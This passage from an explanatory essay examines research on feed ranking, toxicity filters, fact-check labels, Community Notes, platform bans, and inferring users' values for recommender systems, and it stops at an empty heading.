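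The team's "diversified extremity" feed demoted toxic posts and very frequent posters, and made constructive discussion more likely to appear. The researchers compared it with an engagement-ranked feed and a chronological one among 2,000 American partisans in the eight weeks around the 2024 election. They also analysed about 20 million posts, of which almost a quarter contained political language and about 6% were toxic, according to MediaCat's *Study*.

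The engagement-ranked feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more afterwards, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. Users of the engagement-ranked feed came to think that people in their network were more hostile to the other side. They also underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts, although the researchers had expected them to overestimate it. This suggests that seeing more anger in a feed can make it seem normal.

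The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-ranked one, and its users judged other people's views of toxic posts more accurately. After the election they also enjoyed Bluesky more. The drop in toxic posts mostly confirms that the algorithm did what the researchers designed it to do. The findings on perception and enjoyment are more informative because the design didn't guarantee them.

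The university doesn't report that the diversified feed did better than the chronological one, which also exposed people to less contentious posts and gave them a positive experience. Because the diversified feed made three changes at once, including demoting frequent posters, the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the benefit.

The results come from two months on a platform whose users lean left. People also didn't post, like or share significantly more or less with the engagement-ranked feed than with the other two. That is encouraging for a platform that wants a calmer feed, but enjoyment, posts and likes don't measure time spent or advertisements seen, and both of those fell when Facebook users were shown the milder feed.

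### How well the filter separates posts

The filters in these cases differ mainly in how many posts they remove besides the hostile ones. Suppose a feed has 100 political posts and a third of them are hostile, as in Piccardi and colleagues' data. Removing all politics gets rid of 33 hostile posts and 67 others. A filter that catches 90% of the hostile posts and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would remove about 30 hostile posts and 7 others.

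Even a fairly accurate filter can remove more harmless posts than toxic ones when toxic posts are rare. If 6% of posts are toxic, as on Bluesky, a filter that misclassifies 10% of toxic posts and 10% of the others will catch 54 of the 60 toxic posts in every 1,000, but also 94 of the 940 others. Checking only political posts, as Piccardi and colleagues did, helps because a larger share of them are hostile. Moving posts down instead of hiding them also makes mistakes less serious, since people who keep scrolling can still find them.

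With a cut-off of 0.2, the toxicity extension hid some posts that eight in ten people would have found acceptable. A higher cut-off would have kept many of those posts visible and might have reduced the drop in time spent on Facebook, but it would also have let through more rude posts.

A precise filter creates a political problem because someone has to judge what individual posts say. Staff at Facebook considered it "defensible" to ignore predicted comments and shares because this didn't involve judging viewpoints. A company that demotes "support for undemocratic candidates", another of the eight attitudes, has to decide which candidates are undemocratic, and can expect the accusations of bias that Zuckerberg was trying to escape. Piccardi and colleagues found that their re-ranking affected Democrats and Republicans about equally, but this doesn't mean that the filter demoted equal numbers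 of posts from each side or that both parties would accept its classifications.

Users also sometimes want hostile posts. In the 2023 Twitter study, people asked for many posts attacking their political opponents. About three-quarters of Piccardi and colleagues' participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, which suggests that few missed the posts it moved, but nobody asked them whether they wanted the change.

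As with the chronological feeds, people who post might behave differently if a whole platform adopted one of these designs. A political party might write fewer insults once they stopped spreading, or it might learn to write insults that the software doesn't detect. A very frequent poster could open a second account.

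## Warning labels, crowd-written notes and bans

A filter that moves hostile posts down makes users less likely to see them. A warning label leaves a post where it is but marks its claim as false. A ban goes much further than either by removing everything posted in a forum or from an account. Each measure also affects posts and people it doesn't directly target, and sometimes that effect determines whether the measure does any good.

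### Labels and the headlines left without one

After the 2016 US election, Facebook began labeling some false news stories "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Inventing a story takes much less time than checking one, so most false headlines were likely to go unlabeled. Readers who see warning labels on some headlines may conclude that the rest have passed a check. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people make this inference.

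In the summer of 2017, researchers showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines laid out like Facebook posts, half of them true and half false. One group saw no tags, and the other saw the "disputed" tag on six of the twelve false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the group without tags rated the accuracy of the false headlines at 0.220 on average. The other group rated tagged headlines at 0.187 and untagged false ones at 0.229. Both effects are tiny, perhaps because many people overlooked the tag.

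The second experiment, in February 2019, used a prominent red "FALSE" stamp. The 1,568 participants had said they would share political content online, and the researchers asked which headlines they would consider sharing. One group saw the stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines. Another group saw those stamps plus a "TRUE" stamp on three-quarters of the true headlines.

| Share of headlines people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
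|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped "FALSE" | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, no stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped "TRUE" | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, no stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

With only "FALSE" stamps, a stamp cut the sharing of a false headline by 13.7 percentage points, but the false headlines without one gained 6.4 points. Whether labelling helps on balance therefore depends on how many false headlines get a label. If s is the share that do, the average change in sharing is

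−13.7 × s + 6.4 × (1 − s)

Labelling half of the false headlines lowers the average by 3.7 points, but labelling only a fifth raises it by 2.4 points. The break-even point is 32%, which is why Pennycook and colleagues warn that labelling fewer than a third of false headlines could do more harm than good. In the first experiment, where the effects were weaker, the break-even point was roughly a quarter.

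This sum counts every headline equally. A fact-checker who labels the week's ten most widely seen rumours may cover a large share of what people read, even if thousands of obscure ones go unlabelled.

The sum also assumes that the effect on unlabelled headlines stays the same however few labels there are, which is unlikely. Pennycook and colleagues use a model to show that labels would make a perfectly rational reader trust unlabelled headlines more, by an amount that depends on how many headlines she thinks have been checked. Suppose she gives a headline a 50% chance of being true, and believes that fact-checkers make no mistakes and label half of all false headlines. When she sees no label, her estimate rises to 67%. If she believes they label only 5% of them, it rises to 51%.

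If she correctly estimates the share of false headlines that fact-checkers label, labels always reduce her average belief in false headlines in this example. When she believes they label half and they do, it falls from 50% to 33%. Labels can raise it if she overestimates that share. If she believes they label half but they label only 5%, it rises to 63%. Participants in the second experiment were told that fact-checkers had covered 75% of the headlines, so they had more reason than most Facebook users to trust an unlabeled one.

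Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the problem, because an unstamped headline was now clearly unchecked. The share of people who thought unstamped headlines had passed a check fell from 38% to 16%. But people also became less willing to share unstamped true stories. By the table's figures, a platform would have to stamp more than half of all true headlines before people shared more true news than they did with no stamps. People would probably share fewer stories from a small local newspaper that no fact-checker reads.

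Facebook dropped the "disputed" tag in December 2017 and showed links to related articles instead, saying that a strong visual warning could entrench the false belief. Pennycook and colleagues found no sign of this. Warnings worked better on false headlines that suited the reader's politics. They cut sharing of those headlines from 33.7% to 16.7%, and sharing of false headlines that didn't suit the reader's politics from 26.0% to 14.7%. Trump and Clinton supporters responded about equally to the "disputed" tag. Later experiments by Cameron Martel and David Rand found that labels reduce belief and sharing even among people who distrust fact-checkers, though the effect is smaller for them.

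Delay was a more serious weakness. According to a leaked Facebook email from 2017, the tag took more than three days to appear after fact-checkers disputed a story. Until then, the story circulated untagged alongside tagged ones.

*User Perceptions of Automatic Fake News Detection* (2023) cites research in which the label "Rated False" reduced belief more than "Disputed" did. Adding an explanation to a warning doesn't seem to help. In a small experiment on Covid-19 headlines, *Does Explanation Matter?* (2023) found that people rated false headlines as slightly more accurate when the warning came with an explanation than when it didn't. A general warning that some content may be unreliable can also make people doubt true headlines, as it did in an experiment described in *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023).

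All of this evidence comes from surveys in which people read headlines and said what they would do, rather than from people scrolling through their own feeds. Pennycook and colleagues recruited their participants from an online marketplace for odd jobs. Such answers do correlate with how often people share the same headlines on Twitter, but the break-even point on a real platform could be well above or below a third.

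### Notes that need both sides

Professional fact-checkers are few, and many people think they are biased. X's Community Notes, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch, gives the job to users. Contributors write short notes adding context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Under an approach called bridging, X shows a note to the public only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

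A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide everything. X instead fits a model to all the ratings, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula:

predicted rating = general mood + rater's friendliness + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

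The general mood is how readily raters overall call notes helpful, and friendliness is how generous one rater is compared with the rest. The last term is large when the rater and the note lean the same way. The note's helpfulness is the approval that the other terms can't account for, and the note appears only if this reaches 0.40.

Suppose 90 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning people rate two notes. Left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1, the general mood is 0.3, and everyone is equally generous.

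| | Rated helpful by the left | Rated helpful by the right | Rated helpful by all | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 90% | −0.5 | 0.2 | Hidden |
| Note B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.5 | Shown |

Note A is more popular, but the model attributes most of its popularity to politics. The formula gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for a left-leaning rater and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for a right-leaning one, which matches the ratings exactly. Another thousand favorable ratings from left-leaning users wouldn't change Note A's score.

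*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that the system infers users' viewpoints, such as left-wing or right-wing, from the ratings alone, based on which people tend to approve of the same notes. The real calculation is also stricter than the example because it penalises large values, and the penalty on helpfulness is five times as heavy as the one on viewpoint. When either could explain a pattern of ratings, the model therefore tends to attribute it to viewpoint.

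X's published code gives each rater a single number for viewpoint. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X uses only one for now to keep the model from fitting noise, and expects to add more as the data grow. One number may be enough for arguments between Democrats and Republicans, but it works less well for a dispute that splits both parties, such as a foreign war, because the model can't fully distinguish notes approved by one side of that dispute from notes approved by raters in general.

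The rule rewards agreement, which isn't the same as accuracy. If nearly all of a politician's supporters believe his false claim, they will rate a correct note unhelpful, and it may never appear. Notes about doctored photographs or fake adverts are more likely to appear. Contributors also have a reason to go along with the consensus. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) reports that when a note scores badly enough, the system can count this against its author and the people who rated it helpful.

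Bridging also takes time, because enough people from both sides have to find a note and rate it. In the early data that *Birdwatch* (2022) used to train the model, the median note had only ten ratings, even after the researchers removed notes with fewer than five. Most proposed notes never reach the public. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found in 2025 that reposts of a post on X fell by almost half once a note appeared, but by much less over the post's whole lifetime, since much of the sharing had already happened. As with Facebook's tags, a post without a note may also look as if contributors had approved it, when most likely no note had passed the rating process.

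On 7 January 2025, the same day it stopped demoting political content, Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme and adopt notes modelled on X's. Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. The bridging rule addresses that complaint well, because neither side can publish a note alone. But Meta gave up the ability to label false claims that one side insists on believing, and these often cause the most trouble.

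### Closing forums on Reddit

Reddit consists of user-run forums called subreddits, so it can close a forum without banning the people who use it. In 2015 it closed several under a new anti-harassment policy. They included r/fatpeoplehate, which had over 150,000 subscribers and ridiculed overweight people, and r/CoonTown, a smaller forum devoted to racist abuse. Many people expected members of the closed forums to take the abuse to other parts of the site.

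*You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) compiled lists of hateful words typical of the two forums and tracked their use across Reddit, comparing members with similar users who hadn't posted there. More members than expected stopped using their accounts. Those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech. Many moved to other subreddits, where the amount of hate speech didn't change significantly.

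The 80% figure probably overstates how much people changed. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) point out in *Can hate speech be banned online?* that the earlier research counted comments in the banned forums themselves. If someone wrote 90% of their slurs in r/fatpeoplehate, closing it would cut their total by 90% even if they behaved the same everywhere else.

Di Lizia and Shevchenko avoided this problem when they studied a later and larger purge. In June 2020 Reddit banned about 2,000 subreddits, mostly on the far right and far left, for hateful content. The researchers followed 189,000 people who had commented in the 112 largest, counting only what these people wrote elsewhere on Reddit. They used about 20% fewer slurs after the ban. Their slur use also fell relative to that of other people in the same discussions, so the drop wasn't just a result of moving to politer places.

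The most active members of the banned forums also wrote 10% more comments on the rest of Reddit. That extra activity benefits the platform, whereas Facebook users spent about 9% less time on the site when a browser extension hid toxic posts. The results may differ because the extension made everything people saw milder, while Reddit closed some forums and left thousands of others for people to move to. The paper is still in progress, though, and counting slurs misses people who switch to other words to express the same contempt.

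### Communities that move

A forum's members can also move to another site together. In the summer of 2019, the moderators of r/The_Donald, a large forum for Trump supporters, set up a backup site called thedonald.win after Reddit restricted access to their forum over violent comments. Members moved there after Reddit stopped most of them from posting in February 2020. The members of r/Incels, a forum for men who resented their lack of relationships with women, had moved to incels.co when Reddit banned their forum in November 2017.

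Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after. They fitted a trend line to each period, leaving out roughly two weeks on either side of the move. The table shows each community's value on both lines at the time it moved.

| Per day | r/The_Donald, before | After | r/Incels, before | After |
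|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 26,700 | 12,200 | 4,800 | 2,200 |
| People posting | 7,600 | 2,800 | 960 | 180 |
| Newcomers | 215 | 137 | 225 | 10 |

The number of posts fell by more than half in both communities, and the number of people posting fell by an even larger share. The loss of newcomers may matter most in the long run, because someone browsing Reddit for something else could come across r/Incels, but hardly anyone ends up on incels.co by accident.

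Members posted more often on average on the new sites than they had on Reddit, which could mean the ban had energized them. To check, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked at people who used the same name on both sites. These people had been unusually active on Reddit, and they typically posted less after moving, by about 43% for The_Donald and 31% for Incels. The averages had risen because casual members didn't move.

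Among The_Donald's posts about favourite targets such as Democrats and leftists, the proportion that software rated as highly toxic rose by 42% after the move. It rose by about a third among users matched by name before and after the move, so the departure of milder members doesn't explain the increase. The_Donald's users also said "we" more often, which the researchers treat as a sign of stronger identification with the group. The Incels showed few significant changes.

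Some of the increase may be due to differences in moderation. Reddit deleted posts that broke its rules, while thedonald.win left such posts up, so the second site would look more toxic even if people had written the same things on both.

Whether a smaller but nastier community does more harm than a larger one depends on the kind of harm. If the 42% rise applied to everything people wrote, The_Donald would still have produced about a third fewer toxic posts each day, because it produced far fewer posts overall. That is better for anyone who might have read them, but it helps little if the danger is that a few dozen people encourage each other to commit violence. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say they can't tell which matters more, and they followed each community to only one new site. They recommend that platforms ban such forums early, while there are fewer members who could move to a new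 site together.

### After 6 January 2021

Two days after the attack on the US Capitol, Twitter suspended Donald Trump, and within days it removed about 70,000 other accounts. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, McCabe and colleagues studied the effects using data on more than 500,000 American users. Northeastern University reports that sharing of links to false information fell by about half.

The removed accounts had been among the worst spreaders of misinformation, so some drop was certain. Miller and Hendrix (2024) explain in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol Reduced Misinformation on Twitter* that the accounts' followers also shared less misinformation, since there was less of it for them to pass on. Other people who regularly spread false claims, including many QAnon followers, left voluntarily.

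But McCabe and colleagues could not say how much of the fall was due to the removals. The country's shock at the attack and the end of the election dispute may also have contributed. After the 2016 election, misinformation on Twitter dropped as soon as Trump won, without any such removals.

Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, followed 1,778 accounts belonging to people who had answered a political survey, and judged their leanings from the news sites they linked to. Among the people who stayed, those with strong views moved further apart right after the removals, then moved back towards the centre over the following year. Similar accounts on Reddit showed neither change, which makes it less likely that the news alone was responsible. Conservatives were less likely than others to still be active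 on Twitter by 2022, so the platform may have become calmer partly because they left.

Results also depend on which falsehoods one counts. *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that the removals sharply reduced the share of vaccine posts that came from the right-wing community Twitter had targeted. But an earlier version, *Explaining Twitter’s inability to reduce vaccine misinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic*, reported that vaccine misinformation increased after the removals. Both can be true if other communities made up for what the targeted one no longer posted.

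None of this shows what happened outside Twitter. Horta Ribeiro told Miller and Hendrix that the study was strong but incomplete, because people who lose their accounts often go to places like Telegram or Gab and may spread as much misinformation there. When Parler, a network popular on the American right, went offline that same January, its users became more active on other fringe sites, roughly enough to offset the lost activity on Parler.

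Bans on well-known individuals have had quite different results. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) examined 165 bans of 101 influencers. Twelve months after a ban, Google searches for the influencer were 63% lower than they would otherwise have been, and views of Wikipedia pages about them were 43% lower. Parler's users had already sought out a fringe network and knew where else to look, but most of an influencer's audience on YouTube or Twitter has made no such effort, and many seem to forget about him once he stops appearing in their feeds.

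## Working out what users value from what they do and say

A man watches videos on his phone for three hours every night. He may love them, or he may mean to stop after an hour but be unable to. The platform's record of his viewing is the same in both cases. A good recommender would find him more videos in the first case and help him stop in the second.

Telling the two cases apart is an example of value learning, the problem of getting a system to infer what people value instead of giving it a fixed objective. A person's behaviour depends on what they want and how they turn wants into actions, but an observer sees only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation alone can separate what people want from how they act on it.

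### Five explanations of the same evening

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, gives a number for how much each action is worth to the person in each situation. The planner, p, turns those numbers into behaviour, and includes the person's foresight, biases and self-control. Together they produce a policy, π, which states what the person would do in every situation:

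π = p(R)

The proof assumes the best case for the observer, in which it already knows π perfectly. For the nightly viewer, the platform would know that he watches for three hours and whether he would stop if the next video didn't start automatically. It would still have to work out p and R, and many pairs of p and R fit π.

| What he wants (R) | How he acts on it (p) |
|---|---|
| Three hours of videos | Does what he wants |
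| One hour of videos, then sleep | Plans to stop, but gives in whenever another video starts |
| Nothing (every action is worth 0) | Watches for three hours whatever he wants |
| To do exactly what he does (1 point for that action, 0 for any other) | Takes the action worth most at that moment |
| To avoid exactly what he does (−1 point for that action, 0 for any other) | Takes the action worth least at that moment |

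The last three explanations are absurd, but they predict his behaviour exactly. Any other reward function can do the same if we pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and makes him watch for three hours.

Experiments don't solve this problem. Suppose the platform inserts a break after an hour and the man leaves. That suggests he wanted to stop, but only if we assume that people choose better after a pause. A man who loved the videos might also leave if the break spoiled his mood. Asking him doesn't settle the matter either. Saying "I wish I watched less" is also behavior, and treating it as evidence of what he wants means assuming that he is sincere and knows himself fairly well.

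The platform has no safe option, either. Suppose the extra two hours are worth either +1 or −1 to him, and going to bed is worth 0. If the platform always shows more videos, it may leave him a full point worse off than if he had gone to bed. If it flips a coin each night, he loses half a point on average in either case, and no other rule has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an existing theorem to show more generally that, whatever a system does without knowing the reward function, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

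### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this principle favours the absurd rows of the table rather than eliminating them.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest description of everything the man would do takes 10,000 characters. Any planner and reward function that fit him must contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour, so together they can't be much shorter than 10,000 characters. The explanations in the last three rows of the table need only that description and a line or two of extra code, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be.

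A realistic explanation of a user's behaviour probably has to be longer, because it adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain. It has to include how far each of his choices falls short of what he wants, and how much further at eleven o'clock than at nine. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to identify this bias and also explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

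Simplicity also fails to distinguish a realistic reward function from its exact opposite. If we take any explanation that fits the behaviour, reverse all the wants, and reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of what it is given, the two reversals cancel out. The behaviour stays the same, and the program grows by only a few characters. The explanation that a man enjoys videos and pursues what he enjoys is therefore about as simple as the explanation that he loathes them and always pursues what he loathes.

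These results have limits. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is very short, but only if they already knew that explanation. The claim that realistic explanations are longer has also been argued for but not proved, since nobody has a formal definition of "realistic". Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that people disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. Even the order of the questions can change what people say they value. If a description of someone's "real" wants depends on who gives it and when, it contains information that isn't in the person's behaviour.

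Software that infers preferences usually gets past the problem by assuming that people are roughly rational and make random mistakes. If v is how much more the man values watching than stopping, the usual formula is

chance of watching = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

Suppose he keeps watching on 90% of nights. The formula then gives v ≈ 2.2, a clear preference for watching. But if he can't stop, his mistakes aren't random, and another year of data will only make the wrong answer more precise. Ranking a feed by engagement relies on much the same assumption, that users' mistakes are random.

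Yet people judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. If the man set an alarm for ten o'clock, swore at it and carried on, most of us would think he wanted to stop. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs, not drawn from observation alone, about what others are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. A recommender needs them too. Each method below adds a different one, and works only to the extent that its assumption is true.

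### Trusting one button

In their 2021 paper on measuring value, Milli and colleagues rely on one rare action, pressing "See less often" on a Twitter notification about a tweet. They assume that users never press it for a tweet they value, and they call such an action an anchor. They treat value as a hidden variable that is either 1 or 0 for each notification, and use the anchor to estimate how strongly every other action indicates value.

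Some invented numbers show how this works. Twitter had sent some notifications at random and chosen others with its algorithm. Suppose people clicked on 7% of the random ones and 10% of the chosen ones. The researchers assumed that none of the random notifications were valuable and that half of the chosen ones were. So out of 1,000 chosen notifications, 500 had no value, and people clicked on 7% of these, or 35. They clicked on 100 in total, so the other 65 clicks, or 65%, were on something they valued.

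The "See less often" button makes it possible to extend the estimate to other actions, such as replies. Suppose people press it after 0.7% of all clicks. All these presses follow the 35% of clicks that were on tweets the user didn't value, so people press the button after 2% of those clicks. Suppose also that they press it after 0.14% of the clicks that led to a reply. If the 2% rate also holds for replies to tweets the user didn't value, those make up 0.14% / 2% = 7% of replies, and the other 93% were to tweets the user did value.

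Milli and colleagues fitted the real model to three days of notifications sent to millions of people. It handles many actions at once and needs a diagram of which actions depend on which. For instance, nobody can reply to a tweet before opening it. One connection in this diagram turned out to matter a great deal.

| Action | Probability of value, first version | Probability of value, final version |
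|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification in the app | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Watched the video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Followed a link | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replied | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Lingered for more than 12 seconds | 0.25 | 0.95 |

With no information, the probability is 0.5, so the first version treated nearly all these actions as evidence that people did not value the tweet. People often open a tweet before pressing the button to see fewer like it, so the model counted opening a tweet as a sign that they did not value it. In the final version, the chance of pressing the button depends on whether the user has opened the tweet.

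The final version can also learn combinations that a weighted sum would miss. Spending a lot of time on Twitter gave a probability of 0.91 after opening a notification from the home screen, but only 0.64 after clicking one inside the app. The difference makes sense because someone already using the app might have stayed anyway.

The connection Milli and colleagues added is reasonable, but they added it after the first results looked wrong, so it is less impressive that the final results look right. They propose better tests, such as whether the model predicts what people say in surveys and whether fewer people complain or quit when the platform ranks by it, but the paper doesn't report either one.

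The figure of 0.93 for replies could be wrong because the model assumes that people who open a tweet they don't value are equally likely to press the button whether or not they reply. Someone busy arguing may not bother to press it, and the model would then count their angry reply as a sign of value. Five years later, X's former head of product said that predicted replies had been the largest source of ragebait in people's feeds. Notifications differ from the feed, so the two findings don't contradict each other, but the 2021 model could not have detected such a problem.

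The comparison between random and chosen notifications has another problem. If Twitter's algorithm selected notifications to get clicks, people would click on them more often than on random ones even if they valued them no more. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this and call their estimate rough. Selecting for clicks could therefore bias the measure toward engagement, which the data was meant to correct for.

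A platform that chose a different anchor would have to know why people use it. People on Twitter used the "favourite" to bookmark things or to end a conversation politely, as well as to show they valued a tweet, so it is a less reliable sign of value than it seems.

### Watching who comes back, and when

Someone who stays up late watching a gripping but empty series may return the next morning, but perhaps not the next month. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta (2024) build on this idea, using the model of an impulsive and a reflective self described earlier. They assume that the pull of impulsive content fades faster than the effect of useful content. They ignore how long people stay and look only at when they return.

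In their model, every past session raises the rate at which a user comes back, by an amount that shrinks over time:

return rate = base rate + Σ (α₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂t))

The sum is over past sessions, and t is the time since each one. On average, a session causes α₁ further visits through impulse and α₂ through usefulness. These effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂ respectively, with β₁ larger than β₂.

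The next table compares two invented sessions, one gripping and one useful. Each causes half a visit on average, the gripping one mostly through impulse (α₁ = 0.4, α₂ = 0.1) and the useful one mostly through usefulness (α₁ = 0.1, α₂ = 0.4). The fading speeds are 4 and 1, the main values in the paper's simulations, and time is measured here in days.

| Increase in return rate (visits per day) | Immediately | After one day | After two days |
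|---|---|---|---|
| Gripping session | 1.70 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Useful session | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

A platform that counted visits would rate the two sessions equally. It could distinguish them by when the visits occur, because after a day the useful session has more than twice the effect of the gripping one. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a platform with enough data on return times can infer both what the user is drawn to on impulse and what she finds useful. It can then rank items by usefulness alone.

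This isn't a real exception to Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because it relies on the assumption that the slow-fading effect reflects what the user really values. The data show only that one effect fades quickly and the other slowly.

Some of the conditions are also hard to meet. The two effects have to fade at different speeds, and the estimates become very poor when the speeds are equal. The sessions have to cover the full range of content, or the platform can't tell which features the user responds to. And what the platform shows must not depend on when the user visited before, whereas a real feed adapts after every visit.

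Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users whose behavior followed the model. It recovered their tastes well with enough data, but it may need a great deal. The simulation that varied the fading speeds used about a million sessions for a single user, which would take 280 years to produce at ten sessions a day. The researchers suggest pooling data from people who behave alike. In the same simulations, they represented engagement as a mixture of impulse and usefulness. Ranking by that mixture gave users little more than half the possible benefit once the two kinds of taste conflicted even slightly.

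This method would probably fail for the nightly viewer. He has come back every evening for years, so his habit has faded no faster than real usefulness would. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction. The students who stayed on TikTok because their friends did would look satisfied too. The researchers cite evidence that usefulness and long-term retention tend to go together, and they expect the method to be a better guide than engagement for users as a whole. That claim is more modest than the theorem and still needs to be tested on real people.

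Even a platform that measured usefulness correctly might show people some things that aren't useful. Agarwal and colleagues note that the total benefit to a user depends on how often she visits as well as how good each visit is. A platform trying to maximise that total might therefore mix in some gripping content to bring her back. A platform that cared only about visits would also have reason to do this.

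### What people say they want

Platforms can also ask people directly what they value. Cunningham and colleagues thought that platforms could make much more use of signals other than engagement, such as survey answers and quality ratings. The 18 participants in their workshop on using these signals, most of them from industry, described the main obstacles as technical, since platforms don't get enough of this data, some of it is poor, and using it involves complicated trade-offs.

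An employee who works on Netflix's recommender described the same obstacles in comments on *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a 2019 Effective Altruism Forum essay by Vendrov and Nixon. Only a small fraction of Netflix's users give ratings, whether stars or thumbs. The employee wrote that people open an app to do something now and don't want to work on improving it for later, so many controls fail because nobody uses them.

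The employee also pointed out that people say they want uplifting documentaries and then choose crime shows. Their answers partly describe the viewers they would like to be, as with the DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia* that came back unwatched. The employee asked whether, if Netflix recommended the documentaries and more people cancelled, their true preference was not to have Netflix. It might be, or they might have wanted some crime shows after a long day and been too embarrassed to say so. Cancelling is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies here as well.

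The employee suggested that subscriptions solve much of the problem, since Netflix earns money when people choose to pay, not when they watch for longer. This is a reasonable point in favour of subscriptions over advertising, but people also keep paying for things they have stopped using, so a renewed subscription is only somewhat better evidence of what they value than an hour of viewing. Another commenter proposed a lower standard, that a recommender is good for someone if they are better off because it exists. This commenter had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations and didn't think the recommendations met that standard.

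### Letting users set the weights

A platform can also let people choose how it ranks posts instead of guessing what they want. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) gave users of X a slider for each of Schwartz's 19 values, the same values researchers used to compare feeds with people's priorities. Setting a slider to 1 means "show me more of this", −1 means "show me less", and 0 means that the value has no effect on the ranking.

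A language model reads each post and scores how strongly it expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The system then calculates

score = Σ (slider setting × strength of the value in the post)

and puts the highest scores first. For example, a woman sets caring to 1, achievement to 0.5 and wealth to −1. A post about raising money for a sick neighbour scores 5 for caring and nothing else, so its total is 5. A post boasting about a promotion scores 6 for achievement and 2 for wealth, so its total is 3 − 2 = 1. This is the same kind of weighted sum that platforms use, with values in place of predicted clicks and with weights that the user can see.

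The language model's scores are imprecise, but so are individual people's. On 4,562 posts that several people had already labelled, the model's scores differed from the average human score by 0.95 points, while an individual person's typically differed from the average of the others by 1.07.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues first tested whether people could tell that a feed reflected a particular value. In March 2025, 141 users filled in a questionnaire about their values. Each then saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one ranked by a value they cared about and the other in X's order, and chose the one they thought reflected that value more. They were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 89.7% for caring but only 62.0% for independence of action, and it was no better than chance for not upsetting others.

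In July 2025, another 250 people set the sliders themselves. Some could move only one, others up to five, and one group could move all 19. People who had changed one slider recognised their own feed 72.6% of the time, but this fell to 61.5% when they had changed more than one. It didn't fall much further as they changed more. Some people felt restricted with only a few sliders, while others with all 19 found the choice overwhelming.

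Both tasks asked people to identify a feed, not to say which one they would rather read. Recognition is a necessary first step, because a control has little point if users can't see its effect. But someone could easily recognise the feed full of caring posts and prefer the other one. When people used several sliders, the success rate was 61.5%, which means that many people could barely tell the feed they had designed from the one X gave them.

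The feeds that people made bore almost no relation to X's order. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared 188 of them with the original and found an average Kendall's tau, a measure of rank correlation, of 0.06. This means that for two posts picked at random, there was about a 53% chance that both lists ranked the same one higher.

The result supports a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that the present algorithm doesn't reflect the values people want to see. All the posts came from For You, so X had already chosen them from a much larger number, and the comparison doesn't test that choice. A correlation near zero also means only that the two orders are unrelated. Ranking the same posts by length would probably give a similar figure. The sliders don't measure whether a post is funny, well written or from a friend, which people also care about.

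The settings may be aspirational. They correlated only moderately with people's answers to the values questionnaire (0.39 on average), which is understandable, since a person can value obeying the law without wanting to read about it. People's choices increased posts about the welfare of others the most, with much smaller increases for success, power and tradition. Perhaps people find too few such posts on X. They may also have set the sliders to match their aspirations, as the woman at the kiosk did when she answered the survey about fruit. Nobody has reported what people would choose after living with the feed for a month.

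### Instructions in words

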